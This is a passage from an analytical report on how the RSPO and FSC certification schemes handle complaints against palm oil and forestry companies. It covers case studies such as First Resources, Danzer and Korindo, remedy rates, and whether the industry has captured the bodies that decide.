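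Of the 17 communities that tried to complain, only the Kapa people of West Sumatra appealed. Staff from the Forest Peoples Programme, an NGO, helped them find weaknesses in the panel's reasoning and write the appeal. The RSPO then commissioned an independent study of their land rights, and the panel ruled in their favour. The company's owner, Wilmar, appealed that ruling. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia* reports that Wilmar was surprised the panel had decided before the consultant heard from the company. Wilmar later withdrew its appeal. Afrizal and colleagues found that the community's leaders were generally satisfied with the eventual solution.

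### Missed deadlines

Villagers in Pondok Damar complained in July 2016 that a Wilmar subsidiary had taken 600 hectares without consent. Eight months later, the RSPO Secretariat gave them 30 days to provide the land's GPS coordinates and proof that their farming organisation was legally registered. The organisation was not registered, and registering through a notary can be slow and expensive in such a remote area. The villagers missed the deadline, and the RSPO dismissed the case.

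The RSPO was far more patient with PT MAS, a plantation company then owned by Sime Darby. Two communities had complained about the company in October 2012. In May 2019, the Secretariat asked it for letters showing that villagers had handed over their land. The company made excuses, and in August the Secretariat threatened consequences. The company replied that the letters belonged to the Indonesian government and were confidential. It suffered no serious consequences and sold the plantation while the case was open. The complaint was still unresolved in March 2020. It also became the subject of a complaint in Switzerland against the RSPO.

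Under the current rules, a panel can draw adverse conclusions about any party that unreasonably refuses to cooperate. It could have inferred that PT MAS had no letters showing consent, and decided the case on that basis.

The villagers who missed a deadline lost their case, while the company that missed one kept using the disputed land until it sold the plantation. Two cases cannot show how often the RSPO treats the sides differently, and the researchers don't count the deadlines companies missed.

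### One confirmed remedy in 39 claims

The RSPO's database shows what a panel ordered, but not always what happened afterwards. Wielga and Harrison (2021), in *Assessing the effectiveness of non-state based grievance mechanisms*, checked whether complainants around the world had received a remedy. By February 2020, the RSPO had resolved 55 separate claims. Of these, 39 involved human rights, and most concerned land.

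| Result | Claims | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by agreement | 11 | 16 months |
| No ruling for the claimants | 18 | 17 months |
| Ruling for the claimants | 10 | 34 months |

The panel was willing to find companies at fault, ruling for the claimants in 10 of the 28 cases that did not end in a settlement. But only one of those rulings had led to a remedy. In three others, the claimants were still waiting or had given up. In the remaining six, the company or plantation was no longer under the RSPO's authority.

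The one success was in Liberia. In October 2013, an NGO complained on behalf of the Jogbahn Clan that Equatorial Palm Oil was about to expand onto the clan's land. The panel upheld the complaint. The company stopped at the boundary, mapped it with the clan and promised in writing not to enter without consent. The researchers visited four times over four years and confirmed that the clan was still using the land. Clan members said the company had fired members who worked on its plantation. The company denied this. This remedy was probably easier to achieve than most, because the company only had to stay off land it hadn't yet planted.

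The true number of remedies may be higher than one, because the terms of the 11 settlements are confidential and some may have given villagers land or money. Kapa was one of the three cases without a remedy in 2020, but Afrizal and colleagues later found that the company was carrying out the solution. Counting it would raise the total to two.

The two studies can seem to disagree because they cover different complaints and use different evidence. Afrizal and colleagues list 12 Indonesian cases in which a company addressed the grievance, but that figure comes from the RSPO's own records and includes complaints that had nothing to do with human rights. Wielga and Harrison looked only at human rights claims, and interviewed claimants or their representatives to find out what happened after a ruling.

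### Leaving to avoid a ruling

Six companies were outside the RSPO's authority. Three had resigned after losing their cases, and two plantations had been sold to non-members. The panel had suspended the sixth company until it could prove it was following the rules, and there is no record that it tried. None of the six groups of claimants received a remedy.

A company that resigns can no longer sell its oil as RSPO-certified. But suppose certification is worth $5 million to a company, and returning a village's land would cost it $20 million. Leaving would save it $15 million. The RSPO's threats work only when the remedy costs less than membership is worth, so they are weakest in disputes over large areas of valuable land.

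The current rules allow a panel to finish a case after the company resigns, and to recommend that the RSPO's board publicly censure the company. A village could use such a finding in court or in the press. Claimants in Peru, for example, used an RSPO ruling in a constitutional case about land. The RSPO still cannot make a former member return anything.

Some companies change their minds about leaving the RSPO. In 2016, its complaints panel ruled on a 2012 complaint against Golden Veroleum, finding that the company had expanded in Liberia without the consent of local communities. Golden Veroleum lost its appeal in 2018 and announced its departure, but two years later it was still a member and dealing with the panel. The panel issued its final directive on June 13, 2025, according to the June edition of RSPO's *Complaints Panel Minutes of Meeting* (2025).

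### Why fair rules can produce poor results

The RSPO's procedure looks good by the usual standards. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, such a procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable and transparent, among other things. Wielga and Harrison used a database of 45 schemes to compare the RSPO with others. The RSPO was one of only four that published the number and status of complaints, individual decisions and an analysis of the complaints. It was also one of three that offered complainants both translation and an advocate or similar help.

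These criteria mostly measure how a scheme handles a complaint rather than what the complainant receives. A scheme can meet the standard for predictability by publishing time limits, even if its investigations last for years. It can publish all its decisions without enforcing them. The RSPO's panels cannot award compensation, so a villager who has lost several harvests can win the case without being paid for them.

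A procedure may also look more accessible than it is. Some of the claimants' representatives interviewed by Wielga and Harrison praised how easy it was to file a complaint, but nearly all of these representatives worked for NGOs or unions. Villagers who had to find a notary and produce GPS coordinates found it much harder.

The authors conclude that future studies should give outcomes at least as much attention as procedure. This seems right, though outcomes can mislead too. If most complaints were weak, a scheme that judged every one correctly would still have a low success rate. It is therefore more telling that only one of the ten winning claims led to a remedy, because the RSPO had already agreed that those claimants were right.

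### The First Resources case

In March 2021, a group of NGOs complained that First Resources, a large palm oil company listed in Singapore, secretly controlled several companies outside the RSPO. They accused those companies of clearing forest, damaging peatland, polluting rivers and using land without consent. RSPO members are supposed to declare the other companies in their group, because otherwise a member could sell certified oil from its best plantations while an undeclared company cleared forest elsewhere.

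The panel hired an independent investigator and ruled in August 2025 that First Resources had not broken the membership rules. Mongabay's *RSPO sparks NGO outrage for dismissing complaint over alleged ‘shadow companies’* (2025) describes the panel's reasoning on three companies, which the decision identifies only by letter:

- Company A, presumed to be FAP Agri, had the same beneficial owner as First Resources, meaning the person who ultimately profits from it. The panel said this did not make it part of the group, because Company A was not an RSPO member.
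- Company B, presumed to be Ciliandry Anky Abadi, had family ties to the owners of First Resources. The panel said these ties did not amount to control, because the relatives were legally separate people.
- Company D, presumed to be New Borneo Agri, had owners whom secrecy laws concealed, so the panel did not have enough evidence that First Resources controlled it.

The panel also dismissed the allegations about forests and human rights, because they depended on First Resources controlling these companies.

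The reasoning on Company A is the hardest to defend. The RSPO told Mongabay that it could not suspend or sanction a non-member, which is true, but the NGOs were asking it to punish First Resources, a member, for failing to declare Company A. The panel had a better argument on Company D, because nobody had proved control and the panel could not simply assume it. The NGOs replied that the company has access to the ownership records and complainants don't, so the company should have to prove that it does not control a linked business. Withholding the records would then count against it.

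The panel suspended First Resources for three months for misleading it. In 2021, First Resources had described Company A as an "ad-hoc supplier". Its 2023 annual report listed $100 million of transactions with FAP Agri, worth about 10% of its sales, under a heading reserved for related parties. First Resources said that "ad-hoc" referred to irregular transactions and that it had acted in good faith. The $100 million figure is from a later year, so it does not prove that the 2021 description was false, but the panel found that First Resources had played down the relationship. This part of the case is the closest to a dispute over an AI lab's safety claim, because the panel punished a misleading statement without finding that the company had caused any damage.

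The complainants appealed. First Resources also appealed, seeking to have the suspension overturned, according to TipRanks' *First Resources Affirms Compliance with RSPO Sustainability Standards Amid Suspension Appeal*. On December 9, 2025, four years and nine months after the original complaint, the appeals panel upheld both parts of the ruling.

Forest Peoples Programme's *Why the RSPO's Latest Appeals Decision* argues that the appeals panel ignored the plain wording of the membership rules. One clause says that companies with the same beneficial owner "shall be deemed to be part of a Group". According to the NGO, the panel relied on a different clause, about corporate control, and found the evidence insufficient. The evidence included shared owners, family shareholders, common operating manuals and close trading links. The Forest Peoples Programme had also criticised the first ruling,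 so this is an opponent's account of the panel's reasoning. But if the quoted clause applies to non-members, it is hard to see how the panel could have left out Company A.

First Resources took the decision as confirmation that it had followed the rules. It called the suspension an administrative sanction that required no corrective action and was unrelated to its environmental practices, according to MT Newswires' *RSPO Upholds Decision Clearing First Resources from Breach of Rules* (2025).

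Buyers put more pressure on First Resources than the RSPO did. After journalists published similar allegations in 2023, several large customers, including Procter & Gamble and Danone, suspended the company or told their suppliers to stop buying from it. The RSPO has acknowledged that its membership rules do not fully cover members whose owners also own companies outside the scheme, and it was revising those rules in 2025.

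### Losing a membership and losing a certificate

The First Resources suspension applied to the company's membership, whereas a certificate covers a particular mill and the plantations that supply it. A company can have many certified mills and can lose the certificate for one while remaining a member.

Complaints about a certified mill or plantation go to the certification body that approved it. Under a directive from RSPO (2018), the certification body may have to run a special audit with a new team and a new lead auditor. The certification body normally pays for this audit, unless the company caused the problem or the breach came after the last audit. The new team still works for the certification body whose approval is in question, so the RSPO can also bring in the accreditation body, ASI. If the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate, the panel can also suspend or end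 the company's membership.

In four of the 65 Indonesian cases with an outcome (6%), the company lost its RSPO membership. In another five, the company resigned or passed to an owner outside the RSPO, so companies left the scheme in 14% of cases. Wielga and Harrison found almost the same share worldwide, six of 39 claims (15%), though some cases are probably in both studies.

Neither study counts suspended certificates, so these percentages don't show how often a mill loses its certificate because of a complaint. They also aren't directly comparable with the MSC's refusal rate of about one in 20, which measures how often an objection kept a fishery from being certified.

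### Complaints in 2025

The RSPO still receives few complaints for an organisation with thousands of members. RSPO's *Complaints Panel Minutes of Meeting* (July 2025) lists 18 active cases, up from 13 five weeks earlier. Nine were in Indonesia, two each in Colombia and Ecuador, and one each in Guatemala, Peru, Costa Rica, Mexico and Honduras. The RSPO was also monitoring six cases after a ruling or other action.

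The monthly table in those minutes shows eight new complaints in 2025, but the case numbers run to nine, and the table appears to omit one of two that arrived in June. The RSPO had rejected two of the nine and closed one. The new cases included land disputes, river pollution and claims by two employees that the same company had treated them unfairly.

Complainants in 10 of the 12 cases that had passed the initial check had asked the RSPO to keep their names confidential. Only 8 of the 85 Indonesian complaints from 2009 to 2020 had a confidential complainant. The RSPO offers confidentiality partly to protect people who fear reprisals, but as a result outsiders can no longer tell from the public records whether most complaints come from villagers, workers or NGOs.

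## What happens when someone complains about a certified forestry company?

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has two tracks for complaints about companies. A complaint that a company has broken the terms of its certificate goes to the company, then to the certification body that approved it, and then to Assurance Services International (ASI). A complaint about the company's wider conduct goes to the FSC itself, which can cut all ties with the company and its corporate group. The FSC calls this disassociation. Campaign groups have won several disassociations, but the more recent ones took three years or more.

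### A complaint about a certificate

Under the rules in FSC (2014), complainants should first try to settle the matter with the company. If that fails, the certification body handles the complaint under its own procedure. A complainant who is still dissatisfied can go to ASI, but ASI examines the certification body's work, not the company's. Someone who believes a company has logged protected forest must therefore make the case to the firm that certified the company and, if still dissatisfied, show ASI that this firm did its job badly.

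A company's certification can stop in three ways:

- suspension, in which the certification body temporarily removes all or part of the certification until the company fixes a problem
- withdrawal, in which the certification body permanently removes it because the company broke the rules or its contract
- termination, in which either side cancels the contract.

A suspension or withdrawal implies that the certification body found a problem, while a termination may mean only that the company no longer wanted the certificate.

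### A complaint about a company's wider conduct

The FSC's *Policy for Association* bans six activities: illegal logging or timber trading, converting natural forest, destroying areas of high conservation value, violating workers' rights, violating customary or human rights, and using genetically modified trees for anything but research. The ban covers a company's uncertified operations and its whole corporate group. Until 2023, the FSC defined a group mainly by majority ownership. It now also considers who controls a company in practice, which was disputed in the palm oil complaint against First Resources.

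The policy also covers operations that the FSC has not certified, as the case of Vietnam Rubber Group shows. A 2013 report by Global Witness, which investigates environmental abuses, accused the company of clearing forest and taking land in Cambodia and Laos. According to Global Witness' *Certified Failure* (2014), the FSC suspended the company's certification that November but restored it the following June. Global Witness then filed a formal complaint. A panel heard that more than 1,000 families had lost their land to evictions, and the FSC disassociated from the company 11 months after the complaint. The violations took place in Cambodian operations that the FSC had never certified, so an audit of only the company's certified forests would have missed them.

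The current procedure, in FSC (2020), took effect in January 2021. Anyone can complain, in English or Spanish. The FSC first considers whether dialogue or mediation could resolve the dispute. If not, it can accept the complaint as long as the form is complete, the allegation falls under the policy, and "substantial information" supports it, such as satellite maps, official reports or corroborated news articles. The FSC can also open a case without a complaint.

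The FSC then appoints one or more outside investigators. According to its website, both sides approve each investigator, but under the formal procedure they can only object, and the FSC rules on the objection. The company receives the full investigation report, while the complainant gets a summary from which the FSC can remove confidential information. Both have ten business days to respond, though the clause on how the panel decides mentions only the company's response. The FSC can skip the investigation if the existing evidence, such as the final conclusions of a court case, is strong enough.

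Three people decide the case. The FSC chooses them from a pool of six to nine experts appointed by its board. They can keep the company in the scheme, with or without conditions, but they can only recommend disassociation, which requires the board's approval. Neither side can appeal, unlike at the RSPO.

Disassociation requires "clear and convincing evidence", which means a violation must be substantially more likely than not. If the panel thought there was a 60% chance that a company had cleared natural forest, that would probably not be enough.

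A company can stay only if it has stopped the banned activity, no wood from the violation can enter FSC products, and no significant risk to the FSC's reputation remains. The panel then weighs nine other factors. A first offence or an oversight counts in the company's favour, and so does its ability to "drive positive impacts" in its industry or region. This last factor gives a large company an argument that a small one guilty of the same conduct would lack.

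A disassociated company can become eligible again by carrying out a remedy plan, repaying the FSC's costs and passing an independent check. It must then apply for new certificates.

Some complaints do not get past the first stage. In February 2024, FSC declined to open a case under the policy after Greenpeace Canada and the Indonesian group Auriga complained about the paper company Paper Excellence (FSC, 2024). It went ahead with a law firm's review of the company's corporate group, on terms agreed with Paper Excellence, but would not show the campaigners those terms or admit additional observers.

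Questions about the group's ownership soon affected another case. The FSC had disassociated from Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) in 2007, and in 2024 the two signed an agreement on how APP could return, according to Paper Money's *FSC Extends Suspension on Asia Pulp & Paper Agreement Until June*. In January 2025, the FSC suspended that process after it emerged that the family behind APP controlled Paper Excellence. Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy process* reports that the FSC later resumed the process over objections from NGOs including Greenpeace and Auriga.

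### Ten complaints under the Policy for Association

Ten complaints can be traced through FSC records and press reports. The date of the complaint against Danzer is unclear, so the time is counted from the start of 2011, the year of the events it concerned. Any date in the last column is when the company became eligible to apply again.

| Company | Complainant | Time to outcome | Outcome | Return |
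|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzer | Greenpeace | Under 2½ years | Disassociated, May 2013 | August 2014 |
| APRIL | Greenpeace, Rainforest Action Network, WWF Indonesia | 3 months | Company withdrew; FSC ended the association, August 2013 | No; remedy process suspended |
| Dalhoff Larsen and Horneman (DLH) | Global Witness | 1 year | Disassociated, February 2015 | December 2017 |
| Vietnam Rubber Group | Global Witness | 11 months | Disassociated, August 2015 | None recorded |
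| Schweighofer | WWF Germany | 15 months | Probation, then disassociated, February 2017 | November 2021 |
| Olam | Mighty Earth | Unresolved after 7 years | Mediation; breach found in 2023 | Not expelled |
| Korindo | Mighty Earth | About 4 years | Kept on conditions, then disassociated, 2021 | None recorded |
| Djarum | Auriga | 3 years 4 months | Company ended its own certificate | None recorded |
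| Harita | Forest Peoples Programme | More than 3 years | Disassociated | None recorded |
| Alas Kusuma | Mighty Earth | Undecided after 7 months | None by June 2024 | Not expelled |

Six of the ten ended in disassociation, but this is not a success rate because the table is incomplete and leaves out complaints that the FSC refused to accept. The figure is also not comparable with the MSC's refusal rate, because the policy covers only serious misconduct.

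Campaign groups filed all ten complaints. Villagers and workers may file too, but few could trace a company's shareholders or measure forest loss across a corporate group. Auriga did both in the Djarum case. Environmental Paper Network's *Complaint Challenges Certification of Djarum Group Company by Forest Stewardship Council* (2019) says that Auriga linked the main owner of a certified packaging company to two plantation companies that had cleared over 32,000 hectares of natural forest. An independent analysis of mapping data later supported the allegation of large-scale clearance, which Djarum disputed. By then, according to the FSC, Djarum had ended its certificate, which also ended its association with the FSC.

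Companies can escape an FSC ruling by leaving early, as they can at the RSPO. APRIL, an Indonesian paper group, withdrew within weeks of the complaint against it, citing "concerns about the FSC's Policy for Association", according to Lesprom Network's *FSC ends association with the APRIL Group* (2013). APRIL later sought to return, but FSC's *Remedy Cases* lists the company's remedy process as suspended.

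The FSC can continue with a complaint without the company, as it did after a subsidiary of the Harita group gave up its certificate in 2022. It put the case directly to a decision panel instead of starting an investigation. The panel found violations of workers' rights, and the FSC disassociated from the whole group. But the FSC acknowledged that the panel had too little evidence to fully consider the allegations about Indigenous rights and conservation, so the shorter procedure left much of the complaint undecided.

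The three complaints from 2014 and 2015 took 11 to 15 months, while later ones took years. The pandemic was one cause of the delays, and the FSC said it had lost half its capacity, according to Eco-Business' *Delayed investigations raise questions about FSC mandate*. Mediation also caused delays, although it can bring results sooner than an investigation. For example, in December 2016, the campaign group Mighty Earth complained that Olam was clearing forest in Gabon for oil palm. The next month, Olam agreed to stop clearing for a year, and Mighty Earth agreed to suspend its campaign and complaint. Olam later extended the halt.

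The rest of the Olam case shows the drawback of this approach. The FSC did not commission an assessment of the past clearing until April 2020. Three years later, the assessors reported that Olam had cleared over 24,000 hectares in breach of the policy, according to an FSC statement. In February 2024, the two sides were still discussing how to repair the damage, and Olam had faced no sanction.

The prospect of returning gives expelled companies a reason to repair the harm. The FSC expelled DLH, a Danish timber trader, after a panel found that it had taken part in illegal timber trading in Liberia. DLH then drew up a plan to compensate three communities there. FSC's *Dalhoff Larsen and Horneman re-association process concluded* (2017) reports that DLH met all the conditions for returning, including the compensation. But only three of the six groups that the FSC expelled after these complaints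 have completed the process, so the prospect of returning mainly motivates companies that want the label back.

### Danzer

Greenpeace's complaint against Danzer, a major producer of hardwood and veneer, concerned violence in Yalisika, a community in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2011, local people were in dispute with SIFORCO, a logging company that Danzer then owned. Danzer and Greenpeace agreed on the panel's experts. According to the FSC, the panel found SIFORCO indirectly responsible for the violence because it had left the dispute to the police, given them a vehicle and paid for their food. Danzer rejected the finding but accepted the penalty.

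The timber trade thought the penalty was disproportionate. The trade magazine TTJ reported that it punished the whole group for events at one subsidiary and cut off FSC timber from a million-hectare concession in the neighbouring Republic of Congo. TTJ added that an audit by the consultancy SGS had found SIFORCO "could not have influenced violence committed by the security forces". The FSC replied that its panel had considered the audit along with other material. It published a summary of the panel's report but not the underlying evidence, so outsiders could not tell why the panel and the auditors disagreed.

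The objection has some force, because nobody had accused the other concession of violence. But Danzer had already sold SIFORCO, so a penalty limited to that company would have had little effect on Danzer. According to the FSC's announcement, SIFORCO also could not get a new licence, even under its new owner, until Danzer had kept its promises to Yalisika. Under today's guidance, a first offender with a single kind of violation might face conditions instead of disassociation, though the panel would also have to consider how severe the harm was.

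Danzer's promises to Yalisika included a school, a health centre and a road. The FSC asked the Forest Peoples Programme, an NGO that has brought complaints against companies, to check whether Danzer had met the conditions. After the NGO's first visits in early 2014, the FSC's board was not satisfied and required further steps. The NGO checked again and found that Danzer had done enough, and the FSC readmitted the company in August, as WBPI's *FSC reassociates with Danzer Group* (2014) reports. A Greenpeace campaigner was alarmed at how quickly this happened. Fifteen months is short, but a sceptical outside group had inspected the work on the ground, which is better evidence than the company reports the RSPO generally relied on.

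### Schweighofer

WWF Germany complained in November 2015 that the Austrian company Holzindustrie Schweighofer was buying illegally harvested timber in Romania. The panel found clear and convincing evidence that it was. FSC's *Holzindustrie Schweighofer* quotes the panel's findings, including that bonuses indirectly encouraged suppliers to cut more than their permits allowed and that timber accounts were at best "mistake ridden, sloppy and misleading".

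The panel recommended disassociation in October 2016, but the FSC's board chose probation. For about two months, Schweighofer could keep selling under the FSC label while it tried to meet conditions such as accepting responsibility for "certain irregularities", according to Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after ‘scathing’ investigation*. During that time, WWF pressed the FSC about false measurement of incoming wood. New allegations emerged, and the board expelled Schweighofer in February 2017. WWF's persistence probably helped, though the panel's findings had already given the board ample grounds to expel the company.

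Schweighofer, by then renamed HS Timber, repaid the FSC about €116,000 for the investigation, consultation and staff time. This was a small sum for one of Europe's largest wood companies, and losing the label for almost five years was presumably the heavier penalty. The FSC readmitted HS Timber in November 2021 after two independent checks found that it had met the conditions (FSC (2021)). WWF's *HS ends disassociation with FSC* (2021) argued that the company had not yet openly shown that its controls were robust.

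### Korindo

Mighty Earth complained in 2017 that Korindo, a company with forestry and palm oil operations in Indonesia, had destroyed forest and abused human rights. A panel visited Korindo's operations in Papua, and the FSC's board then ordered two further expert studies. The FSC concluded that Korindo's poor performance had caused social and environmental damage, although it credited the company with important social programmes. In 2019, the board decided to keep its association with Korindo, subject to conditions. The FSC's *Korindo FAQ* (2022) explains that the company had promised to remedy past harm and make all its businesses follow the policy.

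The FSC planned to publish the findings on September 5, but Korindo sent it a cease and desist letter. The FSC's manager in Indonesia said it had postponed publication so that its lawyers could study the letter, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Korindo sends cease and desist letter vs FSC's report on its operations*. The FSC says it kept Korindo because of the company's promises, and there is no sign that the letter changed that decision.

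The FSC eventually published a summary of the panel's findings, public versions of the two further studies, and Korindo's responses. It has not released the full panel report, "due to a disagreement with Korindo". The letter may have contributed to this, but the FSC does not say so. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check the most serious reported finding against the original. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FSC's expulsion of Korindo is further evidence of unsustainabile practices* relays the campaigners' claim that the panel found over 30,000 hectares of rainforest destroyed in five years, three times the policy's threshold of 10,000. The campaigners also say that Korindo sued civil society groups in Germany to silence them. A frontier AI lab has less need of a lawyer's letter to keep findings from the public, because its agreements with evaluators often let it redact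 their reports.

In July 2021 the FSC announced that it would disassociate from Korindo, saying the two sides could not agree on how to verify the company's progress independently (FSC, 2021). Korindo therefore lost its certificates, about two years after the FSC's board accepted that the company had caused serious problems.

### Samise and the FSC's own controls

Outsiders can also investigate a certified company without filing a complaint. In 2026, the British investigative group Earthsight questioned the FSC about Samise, a Brazilian timber company. Earthsight said a federal agency had suspended Samise's logging concession between May and July 2023. It also said that in January 2024 the certification body, Imaflora, kept Samise's certificate in force although its auditors had recommended suspending it over unresolved major breaches.

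FSC's *Company Response* (2026), dated March 30, neither confirmed nor disputed these points and referred Earthsight to Imaflora. It acknowledged that FSC has no specific rule requiring a company to tell its certification body when a government suspends the company's right to log. A certification body might therefore not learn of a suspension until its next audit, unless someone else reports it.

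The FSC added that Samise's certification was terminated as of March 24, six days before its reply, but gave no reason. Earthsight's questions may have prompted this, Imaflora may have acted on its auditors' findings, or Samise may have given up the certificate. The word "terminated" does not show who ended the certification, because under the 2014 rules either side can terminate.

The FSC's own controls can catch problems that outsiders would struggle to find, because outsiders seldom have companies' trading records. In transaction verification, ASI compares the purchases and sales that companies report along a supply chain. If a mill bought 100 tonnes of certified pulp but sold 300 tonnes of certified paper, something would be wrong. However, the comparison can miss a fraud if all the companies report the same false figures.

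Testing the wood itself can expose that kind of fraud. Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) cites a study of 52 certified samples, 44 of them FSC-certified, which found that about 24 had a false claim of origin. Even if all eight samples from the other scheme had false claims, at least 16 of the 44 FSC samples (36%) did too. The sample is small and may not represent all FSC products, but it suggests that many false claims never lead to a complaint.

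It is often unclear whether outsiders or internal controls led to a sanction. In March 2024, the consumer group Which? reported that some toilet paper sold as bamboo contained wood. Seven months later, the FSC blocked a Chinese toilet paper company for false claims. But the FSC had announced checks on bamboo supply chains in 2017 and reported problems in those supply chains in September 2024, so it might have blocked the company anyway.

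### How many certificates end because of complaints?

In Ukraine, 29 organisations lost their certificates after investigations, according to material published by Earthsight. That figure is not a yearly total, and it does not show how many of the 29 had been the subject of complaints.

The FSC's public database shows whether a certificate is still valid, and Earthsight has used it to find out when particular certificates ended. After the Ukrainian cases, the FSC added the status "terminated and blocked" for companies caught deliberately making false claims. The new status separates proven fraud from ordinary departures, but a status and a date cannot show whether a complaint led to the certificate's end.

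To work out what share of suspensions, withdrawals and terminations followed complaints, a researcher would need a record of each one, with its date, its reason and who started it, and the number of certificates in force each year. They would also need the date and subject of every complaint, including those that certification bodies handled privately. Matching the two lists by company would show how many of these actions followed a complaint.

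That share would still not show how many certificates ended because of a complaint. Suppose 10% of companies that faced a complaint lost their certificates within a year, compared with 2% of other companies. The complaints might have caused the difference, or campaigners might have chosen companies with serious problems. The certification body's written reasons could help separate these explanations, especially if they stated whether the evidence first came from an outsider or from an audit.

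## Do the industries being judged control the bodies that judge complaints?

People who complain to the MSC, the RSPO or the FSC rarely get everything they ask for, and some of them blame capture. To prove capture, they would have to show that a dispute body's decisions systematically favour companies and that the industry's influence is the cause. The schemes' own rules show several ways companies can influence the people who decide, but there is much less evidence that this influence has changed decisions.

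### What evidence would show capture?

A low success rate could also mean that complaints are weak, that a scheme's rules are too narrow, or that the dispute body has too few staff to investigate properly. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give independent experts a sample of closed cases, hide the companies' names and the original rulings, and ask the experts to decide each case again:

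- if they mostly agree with the rulings and see no serious misconduct, the complaints were weak
- if they agree with the rulings but think the companies did serious harm, the rules are too narrow
- if they find mistakes that hurt both sides about equally, the dispute body probably lacks staff or skill
- if the mistakes mostly help companies, the dispute body is biased.

Even the last result would not show why the body is biased. Staff who are short of time may rely on whichever side sends the better documents, usually the company, even if nobody pressures them. To trace the bias to the industry, the researcher would have to compare similar cases in which companies had more or less influence. For example, panels with more industry members might rule for companies more often, or the companies that pay the most in fees might do better than small companies accused of the same thing.

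The RSPO's history allows one such comparison. *A Review of the Complaints System* (Jonas, 2014) reports that the RSPO had removed members of its governing board from the complaints panel by the end of November 2014. If board members had been protecting companies, complainants with similar cases should have done better after the removal. Comparing panels by their membership would be harder, because the RSPO usually keeps panel members' names secret.

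The First Resources case shows how hard it is to tell capture from narrow rules. NGOs were outraged when the panels decided that the company did not have to answer for businesses with the same owner. Yet Forest Peoples Programme, one of the ruling's harshest critics, partly blames ambiguous membership rules for allowing such a narrow reading. The ruling would be evidence of capture if the panels had read the same rules more broadly in cases against smaller companies, but nobody appears to have checked.

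There is good evidence that the RSPO has lacked staff. Jonas found a large backlog in 2014 and a small, overburdened group of panel members. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Complaints System of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO)* (2016) summarises research that found "significant gaps" in the RSPO's capacity to help resolve individual disputes. Backlogs or gaps in capacity could leave villagers without a remedy even if every panel member were impartial.

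### Why success rates do not reveal bias

Dispute bodies rule only on complaints that people file and do not settle. Suppose 100 villages each have a complaint against a palm oil company, and 60 of the complaints are strong and 40 are weak. A fair panel would uphold 90% of the strong complaints and 10% of the weak ones. Companies expect to lose the strong cases, so they settle 50 of them before a ruling. A biased panel would uphold only 40% of the strong complaints and 5% of the weak ones, so companies have little reason to settle and all 100 cases go to a ruling. Both panels would uphold 26% of the complaints they rule on, so that rate would not reveal the bias.

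| | Fair panel | Biased panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strong complaints settled first | 50 | 0 |
| Strong complaints decided | 10, of which 9 succeed | 60, of which 24 succeed |
| Weak complaints decided | 40, of which 4 succeed | 40, of which 2 succeed |
| Success rate | 13 of 50 (26%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Complaints succeed at the same rate before both panels, even though the biased one rejects more than half of the strong complaints. George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a general version of this argument about lawsuits in 1984.

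Whether people file complaints matters as much as whether those complaints are settled. A village that expects an unfair hearing may never complain, so complaints to a biased panel could have a high success rate because the panel sees only the few that are too strong to reject. Most of the Indonesian villages in conflict with RSPO members never tried to complain, and a fifth of the Indonesian complaints with a known outcome ended in agreement. The MSC's low refusal rate is likewise weak evidence about fisheries to which nobody objected.

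### Who appoints and pays the decision-makers?

The rules on appointment and payment are easier to check than the fairness of decisions. The FSC column below covers complaints about a company's wider conduct, because ASI handles the final stage of complaints about certificates.

| | MSC | RSPO | FSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Usually ASI's staff; sometimes an adjudicator | A panel of three or five | A panel of three |
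| Who appoints them? | ASI hires its staff; the MSC keeps the list of adjudicators | The Secretariat, from its own list | The board appoints a pool; FSC staff choose three for each case |
| Who pays them? | ASI pays its staff; the MSC retains the adjudicators | Nobody; they are volunteers | The FSC, though it invites them to work for less or for nothing |
| Can people from the industry take part? | Not as representatives of the industry | Yes, as RSPO members | Yes, unless they have a conflict of interest in the case |
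| What happens about conflicts of interest? | Adjudicators must be independent of both sides; ASI also accredits the firms whose work it reviews | Panel members declare their own conflicts | Either side can object to a panel member; the FSC rules on the objection |
| Who can review the decision? | ASI can refer an objection to an adjudicator | An appeals panel with different members | Nobody on appeal, but the board must approve a disassociation |

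The RSPO gives the industry the most direct role. Under its *Terms of Reference of the Complaints and Appeals Panel and Associated Declarations* (2017), the Secretariat puts people on its list for three years and can then renew them for two years at a time. In its *Call for Application* (2018), the RSPO asked each applicant for references from two other RSPO members. Five of the RSPO's seven main membership categories are commercial, so a panel that reflected all seven would usually have a commercial majority.

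This majority would not necessarily side with the accused company. A retailer that promises its customers sustainable palm oil may want the panel to be strict, and a plantation company may be glad to see a competitor punished. The RSPO has also had trouble filling the commercial seats, and in one appeal for volunteers it said it urgently needed traders, manufacturers, retailers and banks. But employees of large companies can probably volunteer more easily than people at small NGOs, whose employers can't spare them.

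Keeping the panel members' names secret protects them from lobbying and threats, but it also means that a complainant cannot object if a member used to work for the company. The complainant has to trust each member's own declaration that no relationship would bias their judgement. RSPO defines independence as "being free of bias and conflict of interest". A panel appointed entirely by the industry could meet that definition if none of its members had ties to the parties.

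The FSC tells both sides who will decide. FSC (2021) bars its own staff, ASI's staff and employees of certification bodies from the pool of panel members, but not employees of certified companies. Panel members must support the FSC's mission and are accountable to the FSC. The FSC expected each member to spend about two days on a decision, so they have little time to look beyond the file that FSC staff prepare. These staff attend the panel's meetings as technical experts but cannot take part in the decision.

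Companies and other economic members elect a third of the FSC's board, and environmental and social members elect the rest, so industry has a say in expulsions but not a majority. The board can soften a panel's recommendation, as it did when it first put Schweighofer on probation, but that decision doesn't show that timber companies persuaded it to do so.

All three schemes also depend on money from the companies they regulate. The MSC earns royalties on products that carry its label, the FSC charges fees to certificate holders, and the RSPO collects membership dues and a charge on certified oil. Expelling a large company therefore costs a scheme money, but keeping one that has plainly broken the rules can also be costly, because buyers pay for the label only while their customers trust it.

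### How independent is ASI?

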